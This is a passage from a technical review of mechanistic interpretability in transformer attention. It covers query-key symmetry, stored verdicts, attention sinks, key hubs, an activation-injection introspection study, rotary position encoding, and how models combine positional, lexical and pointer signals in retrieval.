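A model that has two matrices could still learn a symmetric match. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, tested this by dividing the product $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ into two parts:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

The first part adds the same amount to the score whichever of the two positions attends to the other. The second part changes sign when the positions swap roles, so it adds nothing to a position's score for itself. A tied head has only the first part.

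Their analysis predicts that the balance depends on the training objective. When token $j$ helps predict token $i$, training changes $M$ by a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$. If a model learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, each token in a pair can help predict the other, so the changes in the two directions are about equal and $M$ becomes more symmetric. If the model predicts only the next token, earlier tokens help predict later ones but not the reverse. This tends to produce a few columns of $M$ with very large entries, which give a few components of the residual stream a strong effect at the attended position.

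Saponati and colleagues found this difference in many pretrained models of text, images and audio. Models trained in both directions were more symmetric, while next-token models, including GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, were more directional. They also found the difference in 12-layer models they trained themselves. The second, sign-reversing part was strong in the middle layers of the next-token models. However, they measured one product per layer, which can hide differences between heads. For example, two directional heads whose matrices are transposes of each other would add up to a symmetric layer.

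Starting with symmetric matrices also helped most models trained in both directions. A 12-layer model that started this way reached the ordinary model's final loss 20% sooner on Wikipedia and 35% sooner on a larger web collection, but no sooner on a set of online comments. The matrices became less symmetric during training, whereas tying the query and key projections would have kept them exactly symmetric.

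A tied model's performance shows whether separate weights are necessary, but not whether an ordinary model uses its query and key weights differently. A model trained with one matrix may learn another way to do the task, just as models can find *Oslo* through either of two induction circuits. Even a tied model could keep the roles separate, with a request in the vector at a question token and an address in the vector at a story token. To test whether the roles are separate, an experimenter would have to patch a vector only where it serves as a query, or only where it serves as a key.

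## When does the key side do the selecting?

The queries of filter heads lose most of their influence when the question comes before the list, although Llama-70B is equally accurate in both orders (99.32%). Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that in that case the model checks each item against the question as it reads the list and stores the result at that item's tokens, so the final query only has to find the item with a positive result, whatever the question was.

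### Verdicts stored in advance

The key side can do the selecting only when the question comes before the list, because of the causal mask. Heads at *peach* can then read the word *fruit*, and later layers can compute a key that records that *peach* is the right answer. If the list comes first, the key at *peach* can record that a peach is a fruit, but not that it is the right answer.

Suppose that the three entries of a key stand for "fruit", "vehicle" and "matches the question":

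| Order | Question asks for | Key at *peach* | Key at *bus* | Final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List first | Fruit | (4,0,0) | (0,4,0) | (2,0,0) |
| List first | Vehicle | (4,0,0) | (0,4,0) | (0,2,0) |
| Question first | Fruit | (4,0,4) | (0,4,0) | (0,0,2) |
| Question first | Vehicle | (4,0,0) | (0,4,4) | (0,0,2) |

In every row, the correct item has a dot product of 8 and the other item has 0. Only the query depends on the question when the list comes first, and only the keys do when the question comes first. In the second case, copying the final query from one prompt to another would change nothing.

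Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for stored verdicts by erasing them. They replaced the residual stream at each item's tokens with the one the model computes for the same word in a neutral text. Over 512 prompts, accuracy fell to 46.09% with the question first but only to 96.06% with the list first. The list-first result serves as a control, showing that the replacement does little damage when there is no verdict to erase.

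They also planted a positive verdict on an item that neither the donor's question nor the recipient's asked for. Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus, a shirt and a pen, the recipient's question asks for the vehicle and the donor's asks for the fruit. They copied the donor's residual stream at the last two tokens into the recipient, one layer at a time. They also replaced the states at every item, in all layers. The states at *shirt* would come from a run that asked for clothing, and those at each other item from a run whose question didn't match that item, so only the shirt would have a positive verdict. With the question first, the model consistently chose the item with the planted verdict when the patch at the last two tokens was in the early to middle layers. With the list first, the planted verdict had little influence.

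In question-first prompts, the final query still carries some of the condition. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied that query into list-first prompts, in 39.8% of cases the model chose the item that met the condition from the question-first prompt. The model therefore seems to prepare both methods and rely mainly on the stored verdict, which may be why accuracy didn't fall further when they erased the verdict.

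These experiments replaced whole residual streams, so they changed keys and values together. The verdict probably works through the keys, since it affects which item the model chooses, but a head could also attend to every item and read the verdict from the values. The evidence about keys is more direct when the list comes first. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied in a query for a fruit, then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of 552 cases. They don't report this swap with the question first.

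### Keys that attract most queries

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from most other positions, regardless of their queries. It is often the first token, even when that token only marks the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the discovery to Xiao and colleagues and reports that the first token receives 20% to 50% of all attention in some cases. The strength of the sink varies a good deal between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

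The usual explanation starts from the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one even when no key matches the query. Suppose that the first of 100 positions is the sink, with a score of 5, and the rest have scores of 0. The sink gets a weight of 0.60. If another position matches the query with a score of 8, that position gets 0.92 and the sink's weight falls to 0.05. A weaker match, with a score of 3, gets only 0.08, compared with 0.17 without the sink. The sink therefore works like a threshold that a match has to exceed before it has much effect. If the sink's value vector is also small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when there is no good match.

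A sink's key has to match a component that the head's queries share, such as the query bias, which favors the same positions whatever else the query contains. An unusual key alone isn't enough, because selection still depends on the match between queries and keys.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tests the key's contribution in two models that process text, sound and video. The keys of attention sinks had very small norms, but setting their largest entry to zero greatly reduced attention to the sinks across layers. It also lowered performance on two benchmarks, so the models depend on this entry.

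The causal mask helps explain why the sink is so often the first token. Every later position can attend to the first token, but it can attend only to itself, so attention never brings it information from other tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes it a natural place to send surplus attention. Sinks also form without a causal mask. Diffusion language models generate text over several steps and let positions attend in both directions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in these models that move from step to step, often to a blank or a mask token. Giving the models a dedicated sink in a fixed place improved their performance.

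Researchers disagree about how much sinks do beyond absorbing attention. One account is that they stop the model from mixing too much information between positions over many layers. The work on sound and video models instead treats the sink's value as a shared bias, added to the output at every position. These two accounts are compatible, because a head can use the sink to avoid reading other positions while the sink's value makes a small, constant contribution. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence that sinks hold global information that affects what a model generates.

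Some of the work of a sink doesn't need a key at all. In one design, each head learns a number $b$ that competes with the scores in the softmax but has no position and no value:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on real positions can then sum to less than one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this number absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left it out of their final model, partly because it didn't fully replace the first token. In the heads where the number did absorb the attention, a constant had replaced a key, so that key had probably done little to identify its position.

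### Key hubs

A softmax limits how much attention a position can give, but a single key can receive the most attention from many query positions. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features that might make a key draw attention this way, using features from sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning.

Liu and Deng passed each feature through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads and scored every pair of features. They then applied a softmax, as if each query feature had to divide its attention among all the features in the dictionary. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten query features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. By this definition, 2.90% of features in Gemma 2 2B were hubs, 6.15% in Gemma 2 9B and 0.85% in Llama 3.1 8B.

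A key feature can count as a hub without being anything like a sink. The dictionary for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 features, so a feature can qualify by attracting fewer than one query feature in a thousand. An ordinary key feature that matches ten related query features would count as a hub. The calculation also makes all the features compete at once, whereas only a few hundred might be active in a real text.

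To test whether hubs affect real attention, Liu and Deng took up to 100 of them per layer and ran the model on the text that activated each one most strongly. They subtracted the feature from the residual stream at the position where it was active, then measured how much later positions attended to that position in the next layer. The edit left the queries at those later positions unchanged, so any difference had to come through the edited key. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar size that was active at the same position but was neither a hub nor a feature with highly focused queries.

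Removing a hub had a larger effect than the comparison in 88% to 98% of pairs, and the typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large. But the absolute effects were small. The median change in attention ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0029 across layers, and was around 0.001 or 0.002 in most of them. This is partly because Liu and Deng averaged over all later positions, typically 50 to 80 of them. With 60 later positions, an average change of 0.001 could mean a change of 0.06 at one position and none elsewhere, or a tiny change at every position, and only the second pattern would resemble a sink. The published medians also leave out the direction of the change, so they don't show whether removing a hub usually reduced attention, as the account predicts.

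### Reporting an injected concept

In another experiment, the keys seem to matter more than the queries because the researchers altered the activations at the position being read. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a prompt with ten labeled words. In some runs, they added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of the words. The model had to report the label of the altered word, or answer "none". For concepts chosen because models located them well, accuracy averaged over six kinds of label was 54% in Qwen3 4B, 44% in Llama 3.1 8B and 66% in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions.

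Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads that contribute to the answer. Thirty-two "gate heads" affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. The router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, that word's label became the most frequent answer in all three models.

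They then examined how the injection changed the gate heads' attention at the final token. Let $q$ and $k_j$ be the query and keys without the injection, and $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k_j$ the changes it causes. They divide the change in score into two parts:

$$\Delta s_j = \underbrace{\frac{(q + \Delta q) \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{key term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{query term}}$$

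They subtracted each term in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Over the full context, removing the key term had 3.08 to 7.06 times the effect of removing the query term. The next table gives the results for the concepts that the models located well.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
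|---|---|---|---|
| KL after removing the query term | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.121 |
| KL after removing the key term | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.398 |
| Correct reports, nothing removed | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Correct reports without the query term | 43.6% | 67.3% | 83.1% |
| Correct reports without the key term | 32.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% |

For these concepts, the ratio between the two KL figures ranges from about 3.1 to 4.5. The highest ratio, 7.06, comes from concepts that Qwen3 4B located correctly only 1.67% of the time.

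The comparison favors the key side because the key term multiplies the change in the keys by the altered query, so it includes the interaction $\Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j$, which belongs to neither side alone. An equally exact split would multiply the change in the query by the altered keys and assign the interaction to the query side. The choice of split can reverse the signs of the two terms. In the three-position example, changing both sides affected the first position's score by −4 from the query, −4 from the key and +8 from the interaction. The split that Zou and colleagues use gives a key term of +4 and a query term of −4, while the other gives a key term of −4 and a query term of +4.

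Subtracting the key term leaves $(q + \Delta q) \cdot k_j$, the same dot product that a key patch would give. Subtracting the query term leaves $q \cdot (k_j + \Delta k_j) + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j$, but a query patch would also remove the interaction term $\Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j$ because it restores the original query. The reported ratio therefore compares a full key patch with only part of a query patch. Patching the original query into the run with the injection would make the comparison fair, and could give a larger or smaller ratio.

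Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the key term includes the interaction and that the interaction isn't negligible in Gemma 3 12B, where the query changed by about a quarter of its length. The interaction could be more than a quarter of the key's own effect, because it depends on the directions of the vectors as well as their lengths.

Even a fair comparison would probably favor the keys, because the text and the question are identical in both runs and the injection is at an earlier position. The injection can change the final query only through what earlier layers carry forward from that position. The query term was also spread widely over the context. Overall, it was 0.63 to 1.63 times as large as the key term, but a change that raises many scores by similar amounts mostly cancels in the softmax.

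The gate heads also depend heavily on their values. Removing the part of their output that comes from changed values lowered correct reports from 83.7% to 13.9% in Gemma and from 48.3% to 4.4% in Qwen, far more than removing the key term did. The drop in Llama was smaller, from 69.3% to 54.3%. Much of these heads' contribution therefore comes from the changed content they read, which an account based only on where they attend would miss.

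Two other results show that changing the key isn't enough. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models located them in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of cases. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts they located poorly, but its alignment with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. The effect of the injection seems to depend on whether it moves the keys in a direction that aligns with the query.

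### Which cases count against keys as addresses

An address can hold the result of an earlier computation, as long as a later query can match that result. A stored verdict and the change that an injected concept makes to a key therefore both count as addresses.

Stored verdicts do contradict a stronger version of the account, in which keys describe only what each position offers and queries alone contain the request. In that version, the key at *peach* should be the same whether the question asks for a fruit or a vehicle. When the question comes first, the key probably differs between the two cases. Much of the selection has already happened at the items, presumably through earlier heads whose queries at those tokens attend to the question. The final query then collects the result.

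Sinks are a clearer exception. Their keys attract attention from unrelated queries, so they don't help a head find the content that matches a particular query. The lookup account therefore doesn't describe every key, though it can still describe the heads and positions where lookup takes place. Even with a sink, the query affects how much attention goes elsewhere, because a key that matches it strongly can outscore the sink.

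The evidence on hubs fits either view because nobody has measured how many different queries each hub attracts. The introspection study can't decide between them because the request never changed. A more serious challenge would be a task in which the request varies but only the keys affect what the model reads. The Llama results on swapped boxes seem to show this, although poorly estimated query shifts could also explain them.

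For stored verdicts, the missing experiment is to replace only the items' keys in question-first prompts. If the model then chose the item with the planted verdict, and replacing only the values had no such effect, attention would be using the verdict to find the item.

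## Do position encoding and competition between keys blur the division?

Many current language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), so the score between a query and a key also depends on how far apart they are. The softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the other keys. Both effects limit how much we can explain by looking at a single query or key.

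### How rotation produces distance

RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Consider one pair that turns by an angle $\theta$ per token, and write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by $\phi$. The query at position $i$ becomes $R(i\theta)\,q_i$ and the key at position $j$ becomes $R(j\theta)\,k_j$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, their score is

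$$\left(R(i\theta)\,q_i\right)\cdot\left(R(j\theta)\,k_j\right) = q_i^\top R(i\theta)^\top R(j\theta)\,k_j = q_i^\top R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k_j$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the angles of successive rotations add. The two positions therefore affect the score only through their difference.

Suppose that the angle is one radian per token and that the query and key are both (1,0). The score is then the cosine of the distance:

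| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | 0.96 |

The same two vectors match perfectly at distance 0 and point in almost opposite directions at distance 3. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that a rotated vector carries its own absolute position, and the relative position appears only in the dot product.

A real head adds up the scores of many pairs, which turn at different speeds. With the classic settings and 64 entries per key, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 47,000. The slowest pairs hardly turn over a few hundred tokens, so they can match content at almost any distance in that range. The faster pairs can distinguish neighboring positions.

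Content can also change which distance a head prefers. If the unrotated query has length $a$ and angle $\alpha$, and the unrotated key has length $b$ and angle $\beta$, the score is

$$ab\cos\big((i-j)\theta + \alpha - \beta\big)$$

In the example, turning the query by −2 radians makes the score highest two tokens back. Turning the key by +2 radians has the same effect, so a preference for that distance could come from either the query or the key. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mixing of content and position can harm performance. In the paper's alternative, PoPE, the content of a query or key determines only lengths, and the angles depend only on position and a learned constant.

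On a task that requires finding a letter in a string and then moving a given number of places, such as three to the left of *z*, models with RoPE averaged 11% accuracy and models with PoPE 95%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary web text, where perplexity fell from 15.85 to 15.45 in a model with 774 million parameters. Mixing content and position therefore matters most when a task needs both exactly. Even PoPE doesn't separate them completely, because the lengths determine how much each pair counts, and so how the score varies with distance.

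### Fewer coordinates, and a patching error

RoPE rules out most of the changes of coordinates that would otherwise leave a head's scores unchanged, because the scores now have to stay the same at every distance between tokens. For example, the query (3,1) and key (1,0) earlier became (4,1) and (1,−1) in new coordinates, and both pairs have a dot product of 3. But at a distance where RoPE rotates the key by 90 degrees, the original pair gives 1 and the rewritten pair gives 5.

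With RoPE, only two kinds of change to the query and key always preserve their attention scores: rotating both by the same angle within a pair of entries, and multiplying one's pair by a number while dividing the other's by it. *FPTQuant* (2025) proves that these changes commute with RoPE and that reflections don't. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that, apart from reordering heads, no other changes to the query and key weights work. For keys with 64 entries, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096, an angle and a scale for each of the 32 pairs.

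This makes some interpretations safer, because a pair's contribution to the score is now the same in all allowed coordinates. A researcher can meaningfully say that a head relies on its slow pairs, although the two entries within a pair still have no fixed meaning. Some models rotate only part of each query and key, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the unrotated entries match in the same way at every distance.

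Patching a key after its rotation can give a misleading result, because it also copies the donor's position. Suppose the query is at position 10 and an experimenter replaces the key at position 4 with a donor key from position 7. If both vectors are (1,0) before rotation, the score should be 0.96, because the distance is six tokens. But if the experimenter copies the key after its rotation, the score is −0.99, which is the score for a distance of three tokens. The experimenter might conclude that the donor's content doesn't match the query, when only the key's angle is wrong.

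Instead of patching before the rotation, the experimenter could rotate the copied key back by three tokens, or copy the queries and keys together. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves that shifting a query and a key by the same number of tokens leaves their score unchanged. If the donor prompt has ten extra tokens at the start, copying the rotated queries and all the rotated keys therefore preserves the donor's scores, but copying only the queries or only the keys changes every distance between them by ten tokens. None of these corrections removes information about position that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, such as an item's place in a list.

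### Heads that follow places and heads that follow content

Suppose a head gives most of its attention to the first of three words, and an experimenter swaps the first two. The head is positional if most of the attention stays on the first place, and symbolic if it follows the word to the second. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the two behaviors this way, using scores instead of weights. The paper proves that a head can show both perfectly only if it gives all earlier positions the same score, and so selects none of them.

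A head that matches the ordering IDs described by Prakash and colleagues would count as symbolic by this definition, because the ID is part of the vector at its token and moves with that vector. A head can use information about order and still be symbolic, as long as it doesn't respond to where the vector sits.

Urrutia and colleagues measured both behaviors in Gemma 2 2B with a text that lists 256 people and their favorite colors and then asks about one of them. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. But the labels also depended on the question. Symbolic behavior predominated when the question was about the first person in the list, and gradually gave way to positional behavior when it was about people listed later. A head's label therefore describes its behavior on a particular input and may not hold for others.

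Dividing each head's score into its rotating pairs gave a clearer pattern. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, moderately fast pairs behaved positionally, and the fastest produced nearly uniform attention. One head in layer 12 scored fairly high on both measures because it used slow and moderately fast pairs together.

Urrutia and colleagues tested whether rotation speed causes these differences by training small models with a single attention head and controlling the angles it could use. The head could not learn to return the symbol at a given position when rotation was slow, or to find a matching symbol when it was fast. A third task, finding the *last* occurrence of a symbol, needs both abilities. A head with one angle failed at it, while a head with one unrotated pair and one that rotated suitably slowly succeeded.

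The solution to the numbered-place task fits poorly with the idea that keys hold addresses. Before rotation, all the keys pointed in the same direction, so their content could not distinguish one position from another, and RoPE supplied the whole address. Each query still held the request, because its angle encoded the place to read.

In a second study, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In the number puzzle, each number gives how many places to step back, and in the letter puzzle, each letter identifies the next pair to find. Both models reached their best accuracy only once their heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, while the number puzzle needed both kinds.

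The letter model also worked far better on longer inputs. Its accuracy stayed above 90% at up to 53 times the training length, whereas the number model hardly worked beyond its training length. The mathematics of the constructed heads suggests why. With angles taken from the trained models, the best score can exceed the second best by at most 0.20 for stepping back and 0.27 for matching letters at a length of 10. At a length of 100, these limits fall to 0.002 and 0.13.

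GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap when tested without extended reasoning on one-step versions. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence about attention because the experiment measured only answers, and a model can miscount for other reasons.

### Measuring content with the rotation removed

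A researcher can try to isolate the content part of a score by leaving out the rotation. Write $R_{j-i}$ for the combined rotation of all the pairs. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the score, again without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, into

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top \left(R_{j-i} - I\right) W_K\, x_j$$

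The first term is the unrotated score, and the second is the change due to distance. Bento uses only the weights to estimate how strongly position could affect a head, comparing the sizes of the matrices in the two terms, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. In four models, heads with stronger induction behavior tended to have lower estimates, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. We would expect this of heads that look for the same content at any distance.

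The measure describes what a head could do rather than what it does on a given text. It also counts parts of the score that don't affect the softmax output because they are the same for every key. Calling the first term "content" is partly a convention, since it is the score at distance 0. If a head's score peaks two tokens back, that term already reflects a preference about distance.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, use the unrotated score to study multiple-choice questions. They compare the query at the end of the prompt with the key at the line break after each option. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.2% of questions correctly, but the option with the highest unrotated score in a single head was right 64.0% of the time. They chose the head using a separate 5% of the questions. Switching off all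 the heads that selected options well brought the model's accuracy close to chance.

The query and keys in such a head therefore contain a match that the model's answer often doesn't reflect. The option with the highest unrotated score may still not get the most attention, because the model applies the rotation. The score is useful for finding heads worth testing, but showing where they attend requires the actual attention weights.

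### Competition between keys

Even a query and key with a fixed score don't have a fixed attention weight. In the three-position example, the query (2,0,0,0) gives scores of 4, 0 and 0. Changing the second key from (0,4,0,0) to (4,4,0,0) raises its score to 4:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original weights | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
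| New scores | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| New weights | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |

The first position loses almost half of the attention, although its key and the query haven't changed. How much attention a position gets therefore depends on the query and the whole set of keys. A key can match a query very well and still get little attention if another key matches equally well, as the competing keys in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did.

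The ratio between two weights, on which Zeng and colleagues based their selectivity measure, is more stable. The first position still gets about 55 times as much attention as the third. To tell whether a patch changed a particular match, an experimenter should look at scores or ratios, since a change in one weight could come from a key elsewhere in the text.

Competition also grows with the length of the text. If one position has a score of 4 and all the others have 0, its weight is 0.965 among three positions, 0.36 among 100 and 0.05 among 1,000. To keep a weight of 0.965 among 1,000 positions, its score would have to rise to about 10.2. If a model's scores have an upper limit, a long enough text will spread attention thinly, whether the head attends by position or by content.

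### Three ways to find one item

Several matches can also compete or cooperate in finding a single item. *Mixing Mechanisms* examines three kinds of retrieval: by place in the list, by the paired word (lexical) and by a direct pointer (reflexive). These normally lead to the same answer, so the paper uses a crossed design to separate them.

In the recipient prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the donor's final token into the recipient, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

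| What the copied state uses | What it finds in the recipient | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Tim's drink | Tea |
| Place in the list | The second pair | Jam |
| The word in the question | Ann's pair | Ale |
| A pointer to the donor's answer | The word *pie* | Pie |

The last row could also mean that the patch had copied the answer. To test this, the researchers used donors whose answer, such as *cod*, didn't appear in the recipient. The model did not answer *cod* after the same patch, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the first patch carried a pointer that needs a matching word in the text, and the later one carried the word itself.

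A pointer is useful because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. If the text says that Tim loves tea and the question is who loves tea, the key at *Tim* can't contain *tea*, which comes later. But the token *tea* can hold a pointer back to *Tim*, which the same word in the question can collect and pass to the final token. In Gemma 2 2B, blocking the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in its group than the question word, blocking the question word from attending to any of the listed items left accuracy at 90%, because the question word was enough to identify the pair.

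The balance between the three signals depends on where the item is. In lists of 20 groups with three items each, position was least reliable in the middle of the list, where it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive signals each pointed to a single item. The model relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical signal when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle of the group.

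Longer lists made place less reliable for middle groups. This was mostly because they had more items, since padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group lists changed little. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and place carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

The researchers then built a simple model of how the signals combine. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups indicated by place, word and pointer. The predicted logit for group $i$ is

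$$Y_i = w_P\, \mathcal{N}\big(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2\big) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve around the indicated place, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place. The brackets equal 1 for the indicated group and 0 for the others, and the weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ depend on which group is indicated. They fitted this to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three indices and tested it on held-out combinations. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual answer probabilities in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical.

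| Signals in the model | Answer first in its group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Place and pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Place and word | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Place only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Place only, as an exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| No signal, all groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares a model that uses all three signals, which scores about 0.95, with one that uses only an exact place, which scores about 0.44. This overstates the case against place, because a place-only model that allows for near misses does much better, although adding the other two signals still clearly improves it. The scores are for probabilities averaged over many prompts, so they don't show that the model predicts individual answers equally well. The simple sum also leaves out some interactions. For example,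 the lexical signal had more effect when it pointed near the indicated place and less when it pointed near the reflexive one.

A single address and a single request can't describe such a lookup. The item *tea* can be found as the fourth drink, as Tim's drink or through a pointer to *tea*, and the final token can hold information that matches each of these. Suppose a match on position adds 3 to the right item's score and 2 to the score of each of its two neighbors. Position then narrows the search to these three items, but the right one gets only 0.58 of the attention among them. If a match on Tim's name adds another 2 to its score, its share rises to 0.91.

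The patches in this study replaced whole residual streams, so they don't show whether the three matches happen in the same heads, or even whether each one works through queries and keys. The results still affect how to interpret narrower experiments. If an experimenter changes only the place in a query, the name and the pointer may still favor the original item. A weak effect would then show that place was not decisive, but the query could still contain information about what to look for.
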